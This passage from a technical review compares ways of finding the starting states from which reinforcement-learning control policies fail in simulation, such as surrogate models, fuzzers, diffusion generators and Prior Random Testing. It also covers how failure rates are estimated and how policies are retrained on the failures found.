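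A log may contain too few failures to train a classifier. After Biagiola and Tonella made the training tasks easier, only 17 usable failures remained for parking and 13 for driving. They then trained a regressor to predict how close an episode came to failure, so that it could also learn from near misses. For driving, they measured closeness by the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road. For the humanoid, they used how near its body came to the height limits.

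With 100 starts per search, the regressor found 10 failures in driving and the classifier found 3. In the humanoid task, the regressor found 12 and the classifier found 3. In parking, where a longer episode counted as closer to failure, each found 3.

### Searching the predictions

INDAGO can search with a genetic algorithm or with hill climbing, which improves one start at a time:

1. Begin with a random start or one that caused a failure in training.
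2. Make several mutants of it and calculate each one's predicted failure probability.
3. Move to the candidate with the highest prediction, and repeat until the time runs out.
4. Run the policy from the final start.

Biagiola and Tonella allowed five seconds per search for parking and the humanoid, and 30 seconds for driving. During each search, the program can score many candidate starting states without running the policy from any of them.

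The mutations can be random or guided by saliency, which measures how strongly each number in the starting state affects the prediction. The program calculates the slope of the prediction with respect to each number, picks the number with the steepest slope, and changes it in the direction that raises the prediction. In the parking task, for example, it might turn the car to face away from its target. Slopes are less meaningful in the driving task, which codes each type of track section, such as a left or right curve, as a whole number, because a small change in the code doesn't represent a small change in the track.

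A starting state that led to a failure in training can be a useful place to begin testing, even if the finished policy now succeeds from it. The policy may only narrowly succeed, so a small change to the state can make it fail again.

### How DreamTest scores a start

The log usually also records every observation, action and reward, but INDAGO does not use them. DreamTest, by Xu and colleagues, uses these records to train a world model, which predicts what happens next from the current situation and the chosen action. DreamTest repeats these predictions to produce a rough version of a whole episode, called an imagined episode, without running the simulator or the policy.

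At each step, the model has two lists of numbers. The first, h, summarises the episode so far. The second, z, is a random draw that allows the same start to lead to different episodes. For a candidate start c, DreamTest works as follows:

1. Calculate the first summary, h₀, from c, and draw z₀ from a distribution that depends on h₀.
2. Predict the policy's next action from h and z.
3. Update h using the old h and z, the predicted action, and c.
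4. Draw a new z from a distribution that depends on the new h.
5. Estimate d, the probability that the episode ends at this step, and y, a failure score for an episode that ends here.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a fixed maximum length.

World models of this type normally begin with observations from a real episode. A candidate start has no such observations, so Xu and colleagues added a network that calculates h₀ from the start alone. They also feed c into every update so that the model still has the shape of the road when the imagined car approaches a bend.

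The score of one imagined episode is

s = Σ Sₜ₋₁ × dₜ × yₜ, with Sₜ₋₁ = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₜ₋₁).

Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode is still running after step t − 1, and S₀ is 1. The formula weights the failure score at step t by Sₜ₋₁dₜ, the probability that the episode ends at that step. DreamTest averages s over K imagined episodes to score the starting state.

Here is a made-up episode that stops after three steps.

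| Step | d | Still running before this step | Weight | y | Weight × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.135 |

The score is 0.515. The probability of ending at step 3 is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, but the imagined episode stops there, so DreamTest adds the remaining 0.36 to that step's weight.

Xu and colleagues need the weights because they train y only on the final step of each logged episode, so y has little meaning at steps where the episode is unlikely to end. They use the score only to rank starts. It is not a failure probability, because they train the model on extra failures.

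### Stale labels

The log records whether the policy failed from each starting state during training, but the finished policy may get a different result from the same state. Xu and colleagues call such labels stale. To measure the problem, they ran the finished policy from most of the logged starting states.

| Task | Starts re-run | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Labels changed |
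|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.9% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 10.0% |

The problem looks small in the last column because most starts pass both times. Judging by the failure rates in the logs, the finished policy passed from about 60% of the starts logged as failures in Parking and Humanoid, and about 38% in DonkeyCar.

Learning cannot be the only reason the labels changed. If the policy had only improved, few passes would have become failures, but in Humanoid there were nearly as many new failures as new passes, and in DonkeyCar there were more. Biagiola and Tonella treat both simulators as non-deterministic, so the finished policy might pass on one run and fail on another from the same start. Random exploration during training could also have caused some of the logged failures. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labels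 from single runs are noisy. Running the finished policy twice from each start would show how many labels change by chance alone.

### How accurate the predictions are

Xu and colleagues trained DreamTest and five other surrogates on the logged labels, then tested them on held-out starts using both the logged labels and the new ones. They measured accuracy as the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the tester flags more starts. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the failure rate.

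| Task | Labels | Failure rate | DreamTest | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Logged | 0.026 | 0.156 | 0.074 |
| Parking | Re-run | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| Humanoid | Logged | 0.070 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
| Humanoid | Re-run | 0.066 | 0.198 | 0.177 |
| DonkeyCar | Logged | 0.115 | 0.393 | 0.263 |
| DonkeyCar | Re-run | 0.128 | 0.422 | 0.304 |

On the re-run labels, DreamTest beat the next-best surrogate, INDAGO's classifier, by 97% in Parking. In Humanoid and DonkeyCar, the next best was a polynomial model, which DreamTest beat by 12% and 39% respectively. The Humanoid lead was not statistically significant.

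DreamTest's Parking score is the lowest of the three but also the furthest above chance, at more than eight times the failure rate. The figure is uncertain because only about 14 of the roughly 1,020 starts in each test set failed. Even with DreamTest, most of the starts a tester runs will pass. DreamTest is still useful when each run takes a lot of time or computation, and its best combinations found about 12 to 22 new failures per 50 runs.

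DreamTest also had the highest average accuracy on five sets of starts unlike those in the log. For cars that began beyond the usual positions, it scored 0.203, and the next-best surrogate scored 0.083. For target slots the policy had not seen, the scores were much closer, at 0.067 and 0.058.

### What the imagined episodes add

Xu and colleagues tested whether imagined episodes help by removing them and predicting failure directly from the trained world model's representation of the starting state. On the logged labels, the DonkeyCar score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 and the Parking score from 0.156 to 0.121. The Humanoid score barely changed, probably because the robot's starting pose and speeds largely decide whether it falls. The direct predictor was only a linear classifier, so a more flexible one might have closed part of the gap.

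Replacing the weighting in the score with the highest y in the episode lowered the Parking score to 0.039, not far above the failure rate of 0.026. Using one imagined episode per start instead of several lowered the DonkeyCar score to 0.283.

The imagined episodes are only roughly accurate. In DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed. This lowers the failure scores but can leave their order unchanged. The actions are predicted by a model that learned from the log to copy the policy. The log includes actions by weaker versions of the policy, so the copy may make mistakes that the finished policy no longer makes. Xu and colleagues plan to try the real policy instead.

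Training one world model took about 20 minutes for Parking or Humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar. Xu and colleagues average the scores of ten models, which together rank 3,000 starts in about 30 seconds. But hill climbing in DonkeyCar took 30 to 40 hours to produce 50 starts because the program kept failing to build valid roads. Ranking random starts and running the top 50 took under half an hour.

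### Generating starts with a diffusion model

G-Model uses a diffusion model to generate starts directly instead of scoring candidates. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training examples. According to Lin and colleagues, G-Model draws random starts in each round, uses them to adjust the diffusion model, and then generates a batch of new starts to run.

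The model can guide testing only through the choice of its training examples, because a model trained well on random starts would produce more random starts. G-Model's preference for starts that lead to new final states presumably comes from this choice.

Lin and colleagues had trouble training the model, a problem another user had also reported on GitHub. Training did not converge, so the model generated starting states outside the allowed range, which they had to move to the nearest edge. The resulting tests were far less varied than random ones. In Mountain Car, where the failures lie near the middle of the range, G-Model found a failure in only one of 20 attempts, each with up to 100,000 tests. These results may be due more to the failed training than to diffusion models in general.

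### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, needs no training log or learned model. It spreads starting states evenly over the permitted range and begins with the region where the tester expects the task to be hardest.

In one dimension, the method places each new start as far as possible from the existing ones. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and the existing starts are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A new start at 0.5, the middle of the largest gap between starts, would be 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. A start at 1 would be 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, so the method picks 1 first and 0.5 next.

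This rule favours the edges. A start in an inner gap has neighbours on both sides, so it can be at most half the gap's width from the nearest one. A start at the edge has a neighbour on only one side, so it can be the gap's full width away.

Finding the emptiest point is much harder when a start has many numbers, so the method sets one number at a time:

1. Draw the first start at random.
2. For each number, find the most isolated position among the existing starts, measuring distance as a share of that number's range.
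3. Choose the number with the greatest such distance, and give the new start a value at or near that position.
4. Keep only the existing starts whose values for that number are closest to the new one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining numbers, using only the starts kept so far.
6. Add the new start to the list, and return to step 2 with the full list.

Step 4 ensures that the new start is an unusual combination of numbers. A Cart Pole start has four numbers. From about 10,000 existing starts, the method keeps a tenth after choosing each of the first three numbers, leaving 1,000, then 100, then 10. To choose the fourth number, it uses the 10 that remain, which resemble the new start in the first three.

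### Setting the priority and the confidence

The preference for edges suits Cart Pole but not Mountain Car, where the hardest place should be near the middle of the range. For Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues therefore generate the list and then flip the starts within each half of the range. On a range from 0 to 1, a start at t moves to 0.5 − t if t is at most 0.5, and to 1.5 − t otherwise. This moves starts from the edges to the middle and keeps them all evenly spread.

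The confidence parameter, λ, controls how closely a new value follows the chosen position. For an inner gap, the method calculates

new value = middle of the gap ± u^λ × half the gap's width,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. At an edge, it measures inwards from the edge and uses the full width of the gap. With λ = 1, every value in the gap is equally likely. Lin and colleagues use λ = 20, which keeps the new value within 10% of the maximum distance from the target about 89% of the time.

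The tester has to supply a range for each number, the value they expect to be hardest, a mapping if that value isn't at an edge of the range, and λ. The method suits numbers that can vary independently within fixed limits. For a more complicated set of valid starts, Lin and colleagues suggest generating starts in a larger box and discarding the invalid ones.

The method never uses the results of earlier runs, so a tester can generate the whole list of starting states in advance and run many of them at once. For the same reason, the method does not test more closely around a start that led to a failure.

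### When the guess is wrong

The guess cannot describe hard combinations because the tester names a hard value for each number separately. In Cart Pole, a cart near the right edge is in more danger moving right than moving left, but the method gives both the same priority. The tested policy also failed from some starts near the left limit with almost no velocity, which matches the guess for position but not for velocity.

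In Mountain Car, the guessed position was −0.5, but the failures were near −0.3. Prior Random Testing still found its first failure after about 444 runs on average, compared with 2,177 for random testing, although MDPFuzz needed only 96.

If the guess is completely wrong, the even spread still helps a little. Suppose the failures form one block that fills 1% of the range. Random testing needs 100 runs on average to hit it. Spacing the starts so that no two can land in the same block lowers the average to about 50. Even spacing can save at most about half the runs in this case, and less if the failures are scattered.

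## How fuzzing, evolutionary search and random testing compare

Random testing draws every starting state independently, while fuzzing and evolutionary search make most of theirs by changing earlier ones. The table shows how each method works.

| Method | What it keeps | Which start it changes next | How it makes a new start | When it keeps the new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | None | Independent draw | Never |
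| MDPFuzz | A growing corpus | Favours high sensitivity | Mutation | The return fell or the episode is fresh |
| MDPFuzz without freshness | A growing corpus | Favours high sensitivity | Mutation | The return fell |
| Genetic algorithm | A population of fixed size | Favours high fitness | Crossover and mutation | It ranks among the fittest |
| MAP-Elites | A grid with one start per cell | One from the grid | Mutation, sometimes crossover | Its cell is empty or the occupant has a higher return |

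MDPFuzz without freshness is close to an evolutionary algorithm that uses only mutation. If a low return counts as high fitness, the fuzzer keeps only mutants that are fitter than their parents. An evolutionary algorithm that keeps its population at a fixed size by dropping the least fit member would also keep these mutants, because each is fitter than at least one member, its parent.

An evolutionary search can keep a mutant that the fuzzer discards. Suppose the policy earns returns of 90, 70 and 40 from three starts, and 50 from a mutant of the third. The fuzzer discards the mutant because its return is higher than its parent's. An evolutionary search with a population of three would keep the mutant and drop the start with a return of 90.

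The fuzzer puts failing mutants on a separate list and never mutates them, while a genetic algorithm normally breeds from them. MAP-Elites also breeds from failures, and Lin and colleagues observed that it concentrates on mutating a failing start once it has found one. A tester could turn the fuzzer into a mutation-only evolutionary algorithm by limiting the size of the corpus, adding failures to it and choosing parents by return.

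### What the comparisons measure

The simplest measure is the number of runs to the first failure, which software testers call the F-measure. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023), a study of methods that spread tests out, also uses the time to the first failure and the chance that a set of tests contains at least one failure. These measures suit a tester who wants to know whether a policy fails at all, while someone who needs many examples of failure would count the failures found within a fixed time or number of runs.

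A failure count depends on which failures the tester treats as different. Kang and colleagues count two failures separately if either the starting states or the episodes differ. A tiny shift in a car's position can therefore add a "unique crash", even if the car hits the same obstacle for the same reason.

Xu and colleagues count a failure as new only if its starting state isn't already recorded as failing in the training log. In the DonkeyCar driving task, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them repeated logged failures exactly. The other 3.8 covered an average of only 1.1 kinds of behaviour. When DreamTest ranked random starts instead, it found 12.2 new failures of 4.8 kinds. If repeats had counted, the genetic algorithm would have scored three times as high, despite finding far fewer new failures.

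The effort of finding a failure also needs a clear definition. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz needed about one mutation per crash on Mountain Car, but only 1.31% of its tests crashed, or about one in 76. The mutation figure presumably counts only the mutations between an original start and the crash, not the mutants that passed.

### Runs to the first failure

Lin and colleagues compared six methods on policies that failed from fewer than 0.5% of random starts. The table gives the number of runs to the first failure, averaged over 20 repeats. The last row is calculated from the failures in 100,000 random starts.

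| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 62.65 | 70.15 | 444.3 | 524.9 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341.4 | 616.1 | 96.0 | 1,268.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,182.6 | 613.5 | 1,502.4 | 1,116.6 |
| G-Model | 657.5 | 836.3 | At least 96,192 | 4,008.2 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,616.5 | 566.9 | 656.1 | 1,789.3 |
| Random testing | 491.5 | 532.8 | 2,177.1 | 1,261.3 |
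| Random testing, expected | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |

Many of the differences in this table could be due to chance. Under random testing, the standard deviation of the number of runs to the first failure is almost equal to the mean, so the average of 20 repeats has a standard error of about 1/√20, or 22%, of the mean. The random testing results ranged from 13% below the expected value to 41% above it.

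When two methods both vary this much, a difference between their averages is plausibly due to chance unless one is almost twice the other. By that standard, every method except Prior Random Testing tied on Lunar Lander. On Cart Pole, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz did clearly worse than random testing, needing more than four times as many runs.

Lin and colleagues conclude that Prior Random Testing needs at most half as many runs as random testing on every task. On Humanoid, this holds only because random testing happened to take more runs than expected. Prior Random Testing used 41% fewer runs than the 893 that random testing should need on average.

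A single long repeat can also distort an average. On Humanoid, CureFuzz's slowest repeat took 7,858 runs, while the other 19 averaged about 762. Prior Random Testing's slowest repeat took 1,461 runs, so it was more dependable as well as faster on average. Medians would better show how long a typical search takes.

### Counting the preparation

MDPFuzz's average of 96.0 runs on Mountain Car leaves out most of the runs it used. Before the count began, Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random starts from which the policy had passed. The average is too low to include those 2,000 runs. The reported time of 4.68 seconds also leaves them out, because 2,000 runs would take about 9.4 seconds at random testing's speed.

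Including the preparation raises MDPFuzz's average to 2,096 runs, close to random testing's 2,177.1. This comparison is a little unfair to MDPFuzz, because a tester who wanted only one failure would stop if the preparation found it. At Mountain Car's failure rate, the 2,000 random starts used in preparation have a 67% chance of including a failure. A tester who stopped at the first failure, and used MDPFuzz only if the preparation found none, would need about 1,235 runs on average, not counting the extra runs that measure sensitivity. Prior Random Testing needed 444.3 runs, with no preparation.

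On Cart Pole, 2,000 random starts have a 99% chance of including a failure, so the initial sampling would almost always find one before MDPFuzz or CureFuzz had mutated anything. Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication was fairer because it counted the 1,000 sampling runs as part of the fuzzers' budget of 5,000.

Lin and colleagues counted the preparation for MAP-Elites. For Lunar Lander, they took its settings from the code of Mazouni and colleagues, whose search begins with 1,000 random starts. If they kept that number, about 81% of the repeats would find their first failure during this random phase. The result of 566.9 would then mostly measure random testing again, and would be little evidence of how well MAP-Elites searches.

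### How widely the tests spread

Lin and colleagues also measured how evenly each method's tests covered the permitted range. They used entropy, which they estimated from the distance between each start and its tenth-nearest neighbour. A higher value means the tests are more spread out. The table shows the results for 10,000 tests.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
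| Prior Random Testing | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.95 |
| Random testing | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 14.69 |
| CureFuzz | −0.31 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 11.67 |
| MDPFuzz | −0.31 | −0.04 | −0.57 | 2.39 |
| MAP-Elites | −4.35 | −1.14 | −1.20 | −80.61 |
| G-Model | −22.04 | −9.06 | −9.52 | −52.31 |

A difference in entropy corresponds to a ratio of volumes. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz's entropy was 0.59 lower than random testing's, and e^−0.59 is about 0.55, so its tests were as concentrated as random tests confined to about 55% of the range. MAP-Elites' tests were as concentrated as random tests confined to about 30%.

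Random testing already draws from the uniform distribution, which has the highest entropy over a fixed range. Prior Random Testing's higher scores therefore reflect more even spacing and don't mean it covers a larger area.

These scores cover all the tests, including those that passed, so a high score does not mean that the failures were varied. Concentrating the tests can also help find failures quickly, as MDPFuzz did on Mountain Car once it had its initial corpus, but it risks missing failures elsewhere. In Cart Pole, MAP-Elites found many failures but missed those that began near the left limit with almost no velocity. Lin and colleagues say that running more tests would be unlikely to find them.

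### Failures found in 12 hours

Kang and colleagues counted how many failures each method found in 12 hours and averaged the counts over five repeats. They counted a failure only if a second, stronger policy succeeded from the same start. Their comparison includes SeqDivFuzz, the fuzzer by Wang and colleagues that stops repetitive episodes early. The percentages are the share of tests that led to a counted failure.

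| Method | Mountain Car | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

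MDPFuzz came first on all three tasks, but its lead over the runner-up is clear only on Bipedal Walker. On Mountain Car, it found 2% more failures than random testing, which is within the margin of error. On CARLA, the results of MDPFuzz and quality-diversity search varied so much between repeats that either method could be better.

This ranking contradicts the earlier study by He and colleagues, in which CureFuzz beat MDPFuzz on every policy. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz. They chose that version because the replication study had found that simpler fuzzers often do better, so it may have run without the slow freshness calculations.

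CureFuzz may also have run out of starts to mutate. On Bipedal Walker, it found 1,000 failures in every repeat, and its initial corpus contained exactly 1,000 starts. It probably discards an entry after it leads to a failure. If so, the size of the initial corpus limited how many failures it could find. Kang and colleagues note that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard entries aggressively and stopped finding new failures long before the 12 hours were over.

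The methods that found the most failures did not always find the most kinds of failure. Kang and colleagues grouped the failing episodes into clusters of similar behaviour. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's failures formed 2.0 clusters on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model. On Bipedal Walker, quality-diversity search averaged 16.4 clusters, random testing 15.8 and MDPFuzz 13.0, while the other three methods averaged 2.0 each.

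The scores of 2.0 are hard to interpret because 2.0 is probably the lowest possible score. Kang and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which compares distances within clusters to distances between them and so requires at least two clusters. A score of 2.0 could mean that all the failures were alike, or that they varied too smoothly to form separate groups.

### Failures found in 50 runs

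Xu and colleagues gave each method only 50 simulator runs and repeated the comparison ten times. The table shows the average number of novel failures. The bottom row is 50 times the failure rate they measured when they re-ran the finished policy from logged starts.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with its best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other surrogate with its best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
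| INDAGO-Nexus | 5.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Best result from MDPFuzz or random testing | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Expected from random starts | 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 |

On Parking, MDPFuzz found 0.5 novel failures, MDPFuzz without freshness 0.7, and random testing 0.5, each roughly what chance would produce. A budget of 50 runs is too small to test a fuzzer properly, since Mazouni and Gotlieb's fuzzers used 1,000 runs on the initial sample alone. The surrogates, by contrast, had already learned from thousands of logged training episodes.

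The DonkeyCar result for random testing looks wrong. The finished policy failed from 12.8% of the logged starts, so ten repeats of 50 random runs should produce about 64 failures. Xu and colleagues report an average of at most 0.7 per repeat, or about seven in total. Perhaps the randomly generated roads were easier than those in the log.

The explanation matters because the surrogates' advantage over random testing depends on how often random roads cause failures. If the true rate is 1.4%, DreamTest found about 17 times as many failures as random testing would. If it is 12.8%, DreamTest found about twice as many, and the best other surrogate was barely better than random testing.

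DreamTest's lead over the other surrogates was statistically significant on Parking and DonkeyCar but not on Humanoid. The lead also depends on the search method. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm found 3.8 novel failures, fewer than some of the weaker surrogates did.

### When the return is a useful guide

MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and MAP-Elites all use the return to guide their search, so they work best when the return falls as the starting state approaches a failing region. Lin and colleagues plotted the returns from thousands of random starts and found this pattern in Mountain Car. Low-return starts surround the failing region there, so a search for lower returns moves towards it. MDPFuzz and MAP-Elites found failures quickly in Mountain Car, although the count for MDPFuzz leaves out its preparation.

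In Cart Pole, all passing starts earn the same return, so the return cannot guide the search. In Lunar Lander, the policy earned low returns from many passing starts in the middle of the range, so MDPFuzz concentrated there, but the failures were towards one corner. This may also explain why Mazouni and Gotlieb's fuzzers only tied with random testing on Lunar Lander, although they tested a different policy.

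Humanoid has both patterns. Some failing starts are close to others with middling returns, but high-return starts surround the group. A fuzzer that begins near the group can find a failure quickly, while one that begins elsewhere may take thousands of runs.

### The shape of the failing region

Two policies can have the same failure rate but very different arrangements of failing starting states. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes three patterns of failing inputs in ordinary software: solid blocks, long narrow strips and scattered points. According to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), blocks and strips are more common than points.

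The pattern greatly affects mutation but not random testing, which needs 1/θ runs on average to find a failure when the failure rate is θ. Suppose each start is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the policy fails from 0.25% of the resulting square. A mutation shifts each number by up to 0.05 in either direction. The table shows the chance that a mutant fails if its parent is a passing start right beside a failing region.

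| Failing region | Chance that the mutant fails | Chance that a random start fails |
|---|---|---|
| One block, 0.05 by 0.05 | 25% | 0.25% |
| One strip across the square, 0.0025 wide | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 evenly scattered squares, 0.005 by 0.005 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

So mutation is very effective at the edge of a block but no better than random testing among scattered points. Most passing starts are not at the edge of a block, and if a start is more than 0.05 away from the block in either direction, none of its mutants can reach the block. A fuzzer that begins with 2,000 passing starts and has no useful guide will therefore often do worse than random testing, as MDPFuzz and CureFuzz did on Cart Pole.

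Adaptive random testing also relies on failing starts clustering together. If they do, passing starts cluster too, so each new test should be far from the starts that passed. Prior Random Testing follows this principle, and its even coverage gives it a chance of finding scattered failures outside the region the tester expects to be hardest.

Once a search has found a block of failing starts, mutating nearby starts can produce many more failures. This helps explain why the same fuzzer can be slower than random testing to find a first failure but find more failures in total. A tester could use evenly spread starts to find a failure, then use mutation to explore around it. Lin and colleagues plan to study such combinations.

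### How many numbers describe a start

Even spacing helps less when a starting state consists of many numbers. With two numbers, 10,000 tests can form a grid of 100 by 100, but with 47 they are too few to cover every combination of even two values per number. Prior Random Testing needed about a seventh of the runs expected for random testing on Cart Pole and a ninth on Lunar Lander, but about three-fifths on Humanoid.

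Kang and colleagues argue that guidance matters more as tasks become more complex. In their CARLA experiment, where the fuzzers varied 63 numbers, random testing came fourth instead of second. But CARLA was also by far the slowest simulator, with random testing taking about 18 seconds per run, compared with a tenth of a second on Bipedal Walker. A slow simulator favours guided methods because their calculations take up a smaller share of the time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of task complexity from that of simulator speed.

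### The cost of a run

If each run takes t seconds, the method's own calculations add o seconds, and a share q of the tests fail, then

failures per second = q / (t + o).

On Bipedal Walker, 5.56% of the tests in quality-diversity search failed, the highest share of any method. But each test took about 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.12 for MDPFuzz and 0.10 for random testing, so quality-diversity search found fewer failures than either in 12 hours. If every test, whatever the method, had taken 0.3 seconds longer and the other figures had stayed the same, quality-diversity search would have found the most failures.

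Slow preparation can also make a method impractical. Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz's freshness measure took about 553 seconds per test on Humanoid, where a run takes about 0.3 seconds. Preparing 2,000 starts would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched the measure off for that task. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed fewer runs than Prior Random Testing even with its preparation ignored, but Prior Random Testing finished sooner, in 2.20 seconds against 4.68.

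Surrogates take a long time to train but little time per test. Training ten DreamTest models for Humanoid one after another takes about 200 minutes. Random testing could complete about 38,000 runs in that time at the speed Lin and colleagues recorded for their own humanoid task. With a failure rate of 6.6%, it would find about 2,500 failures before DreamTest ran its first test.

Finding more failures per run matters more when each run takes minutes, needs a person to supervise it or uses a physical robot. At ten minutes per run, DreamTest would find about 21 failures in 50 humanoid tests, which would take a little over eight hours. Random testing would need about 325 runs, or 54 hours, to find as many.

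## What found failures show, and their use in retraining

If a fuzzer finds 291 episodes in which a policy crashes, that count does not measure how often the policy crashes, because the fuzzer selects which starting states to test. In the 12-hour comparison by Kang and colleagues, between about 1% and 5.6% of tests on the same Bipedal Walker policy failed, depending on the testing method.

Near-duplicate failures also inflate the count. The 291 crashes that MDPFuzz found in CARLA formed only two clusters of behaviour. Jain and colleagues' definition of a bug state can inflate the count even more, because a single mistake at step 60 can add about 60 bugs.

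Merging near-identical failures would give a better count of separate weaknesses, but it would not give a failure rate, because one weakness might affect a tenth of the starting states that occur in use and another only one in a million.

### Measuring a failure rate

To measure a rate, the tester draws M starts independently from a fixed distribution, runs each one once with a new random-number seed, and counts the failures, k. The count then follows a binomial distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the standard upper bound, which is the largest failure rate e that satisfies

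Σ C(M, j) eʲ (1 − e)^(M−j) ≥ β, summed from j = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate is e. For a 95% bound, β is 0.05. If no run fails, only the term for j = 0 remains, so (1 − e)^M = β and

e = 1 − β^(1/M).

With 3,000 runs and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the policy's failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000), or about 0.1%. A policy with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run. For M runs with no failures, the bound is approximately 3/M.

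When some runs fail, a two-sided interval is more informative. Lin and colleagues found 226 failures in 100,000 random Cart Pole starts, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.20% to 0.26% for the failure rate. Kang and colleagues measured a failure rate of 1.6% for their Bipedal Walker policy over 1,000 random starts, which gives a much wider interval of 0.9% to 2.6%.

### Correcting for a guided search

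Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling with their failure predictor. The same method can correct for other ways of choosing starts, but only if the tester knows the probability of drawing each start.

Let ρ(s) be the probability of start s in ordinary use, q(s) the probability that the tester draws it, and F(s) the probability that the policy fails from it. The failure rate in ordinary use is

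P = Σ ρ(s) F(s) = Σ q(s) × [ρ(s) / q(s)] × F(s).

The second sum is an average over starts drawn from q, in which each failure counts as w(s) = ρ(s) / q(s) failures. The tester therefore runs N starts drawn from q, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by N. (For continuous starts, densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums.)

In a made-up example, 1% of the starting states that occur in use lie in a region the tester expects to be hard, and the tester starts 500 of 1,000 test runs there.

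| Region | Share of starts in use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |

The policy failed in 10.1% of the tests, but its estimated failure rate in use is 3.98 / 1,000, or about 0.4%. The single failure outside the hard region contributes almost as much to this estimate as the other 100 combined.

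Now suppose the tester spends all 1,000 runs in the hard region. Each failure has a weight of 0.01, and about 200 runs fail, so the estimate is 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.013 percentage points. If the policy also fails from one in 500 of the other starts, the true rate is still about 0.4%. The estimate misses about half of the failures, and its small standard error doesn't account for them.

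*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a similar result for samplers built from normal distributions. If the sampler misses an important part of the failing region, the estimate is systematically too low, and this error can be undetectable from the test data. The risk is greater when failures lie in several separate regions. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that efficient sampling often has to cover more than one.

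Dietrich and colleagues guard against this with a defensive mixture, drawing starts from the suspected region with probability α and from the ordinary distribution otherwise. Every start that can occur in use can then also occur in the test, and no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α).

This method was tested on a simulated quadrotor whose height had to stay within limits. The map of the failing region missed some failures, but the mixture distribution could still sample those starting states. After a million runs, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the binomial bound. The true rate was about 1.37%.

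The weighted bound is looser than the binomial bound when no run fails, because it must allow for a heavily weighted failure that the test missed. With 3,000 runs, α = 0.5 and no failures, Dietrich and colleagues' formula gives a 95% bound of about 0.57%, nearly six times the binomial bound. Plain random starts are therefore better when the tester expects every run to pass.

Correcting a fuzzer's results in this way is difficult. A program could calculate each mutant's probability from the current selection weights and mutation rule, but a start far from every corpus entry has little or no chance of being drawn, so its weight would be very large or undefined.

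Any failure rate also depends on how often the policy is assumed to start from each state in real use. If the hard region in the example made up 5% of those starts instead of 1%, the same 1,000 runs would give an estimate of 1.19%, three times as high. The tester can recalculate the weights without running the policy again, but only data on where the policy actually starts can show which percentage is right. The 0.1% bound likewise applies only to the distribution that supplied the 3,000 starts.

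### Retraining on the failures

Found failures can be useful to a developer even without a failure rate, because the developer can train on them. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the ACAS Xu networks, continuing to train the finished networks on new data. They used 13,600 frames from crash episodes, which they labelled by hand with the best actions for avoiding the collisions, and another 13,600 frames from random episodes. They then ran the fuzzer again with the same settings.

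After the repair, the number of crashes found in 12 hours fell from 139 to 29. On 3,000 random starts that did not lead to crashes, the average return was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after it.

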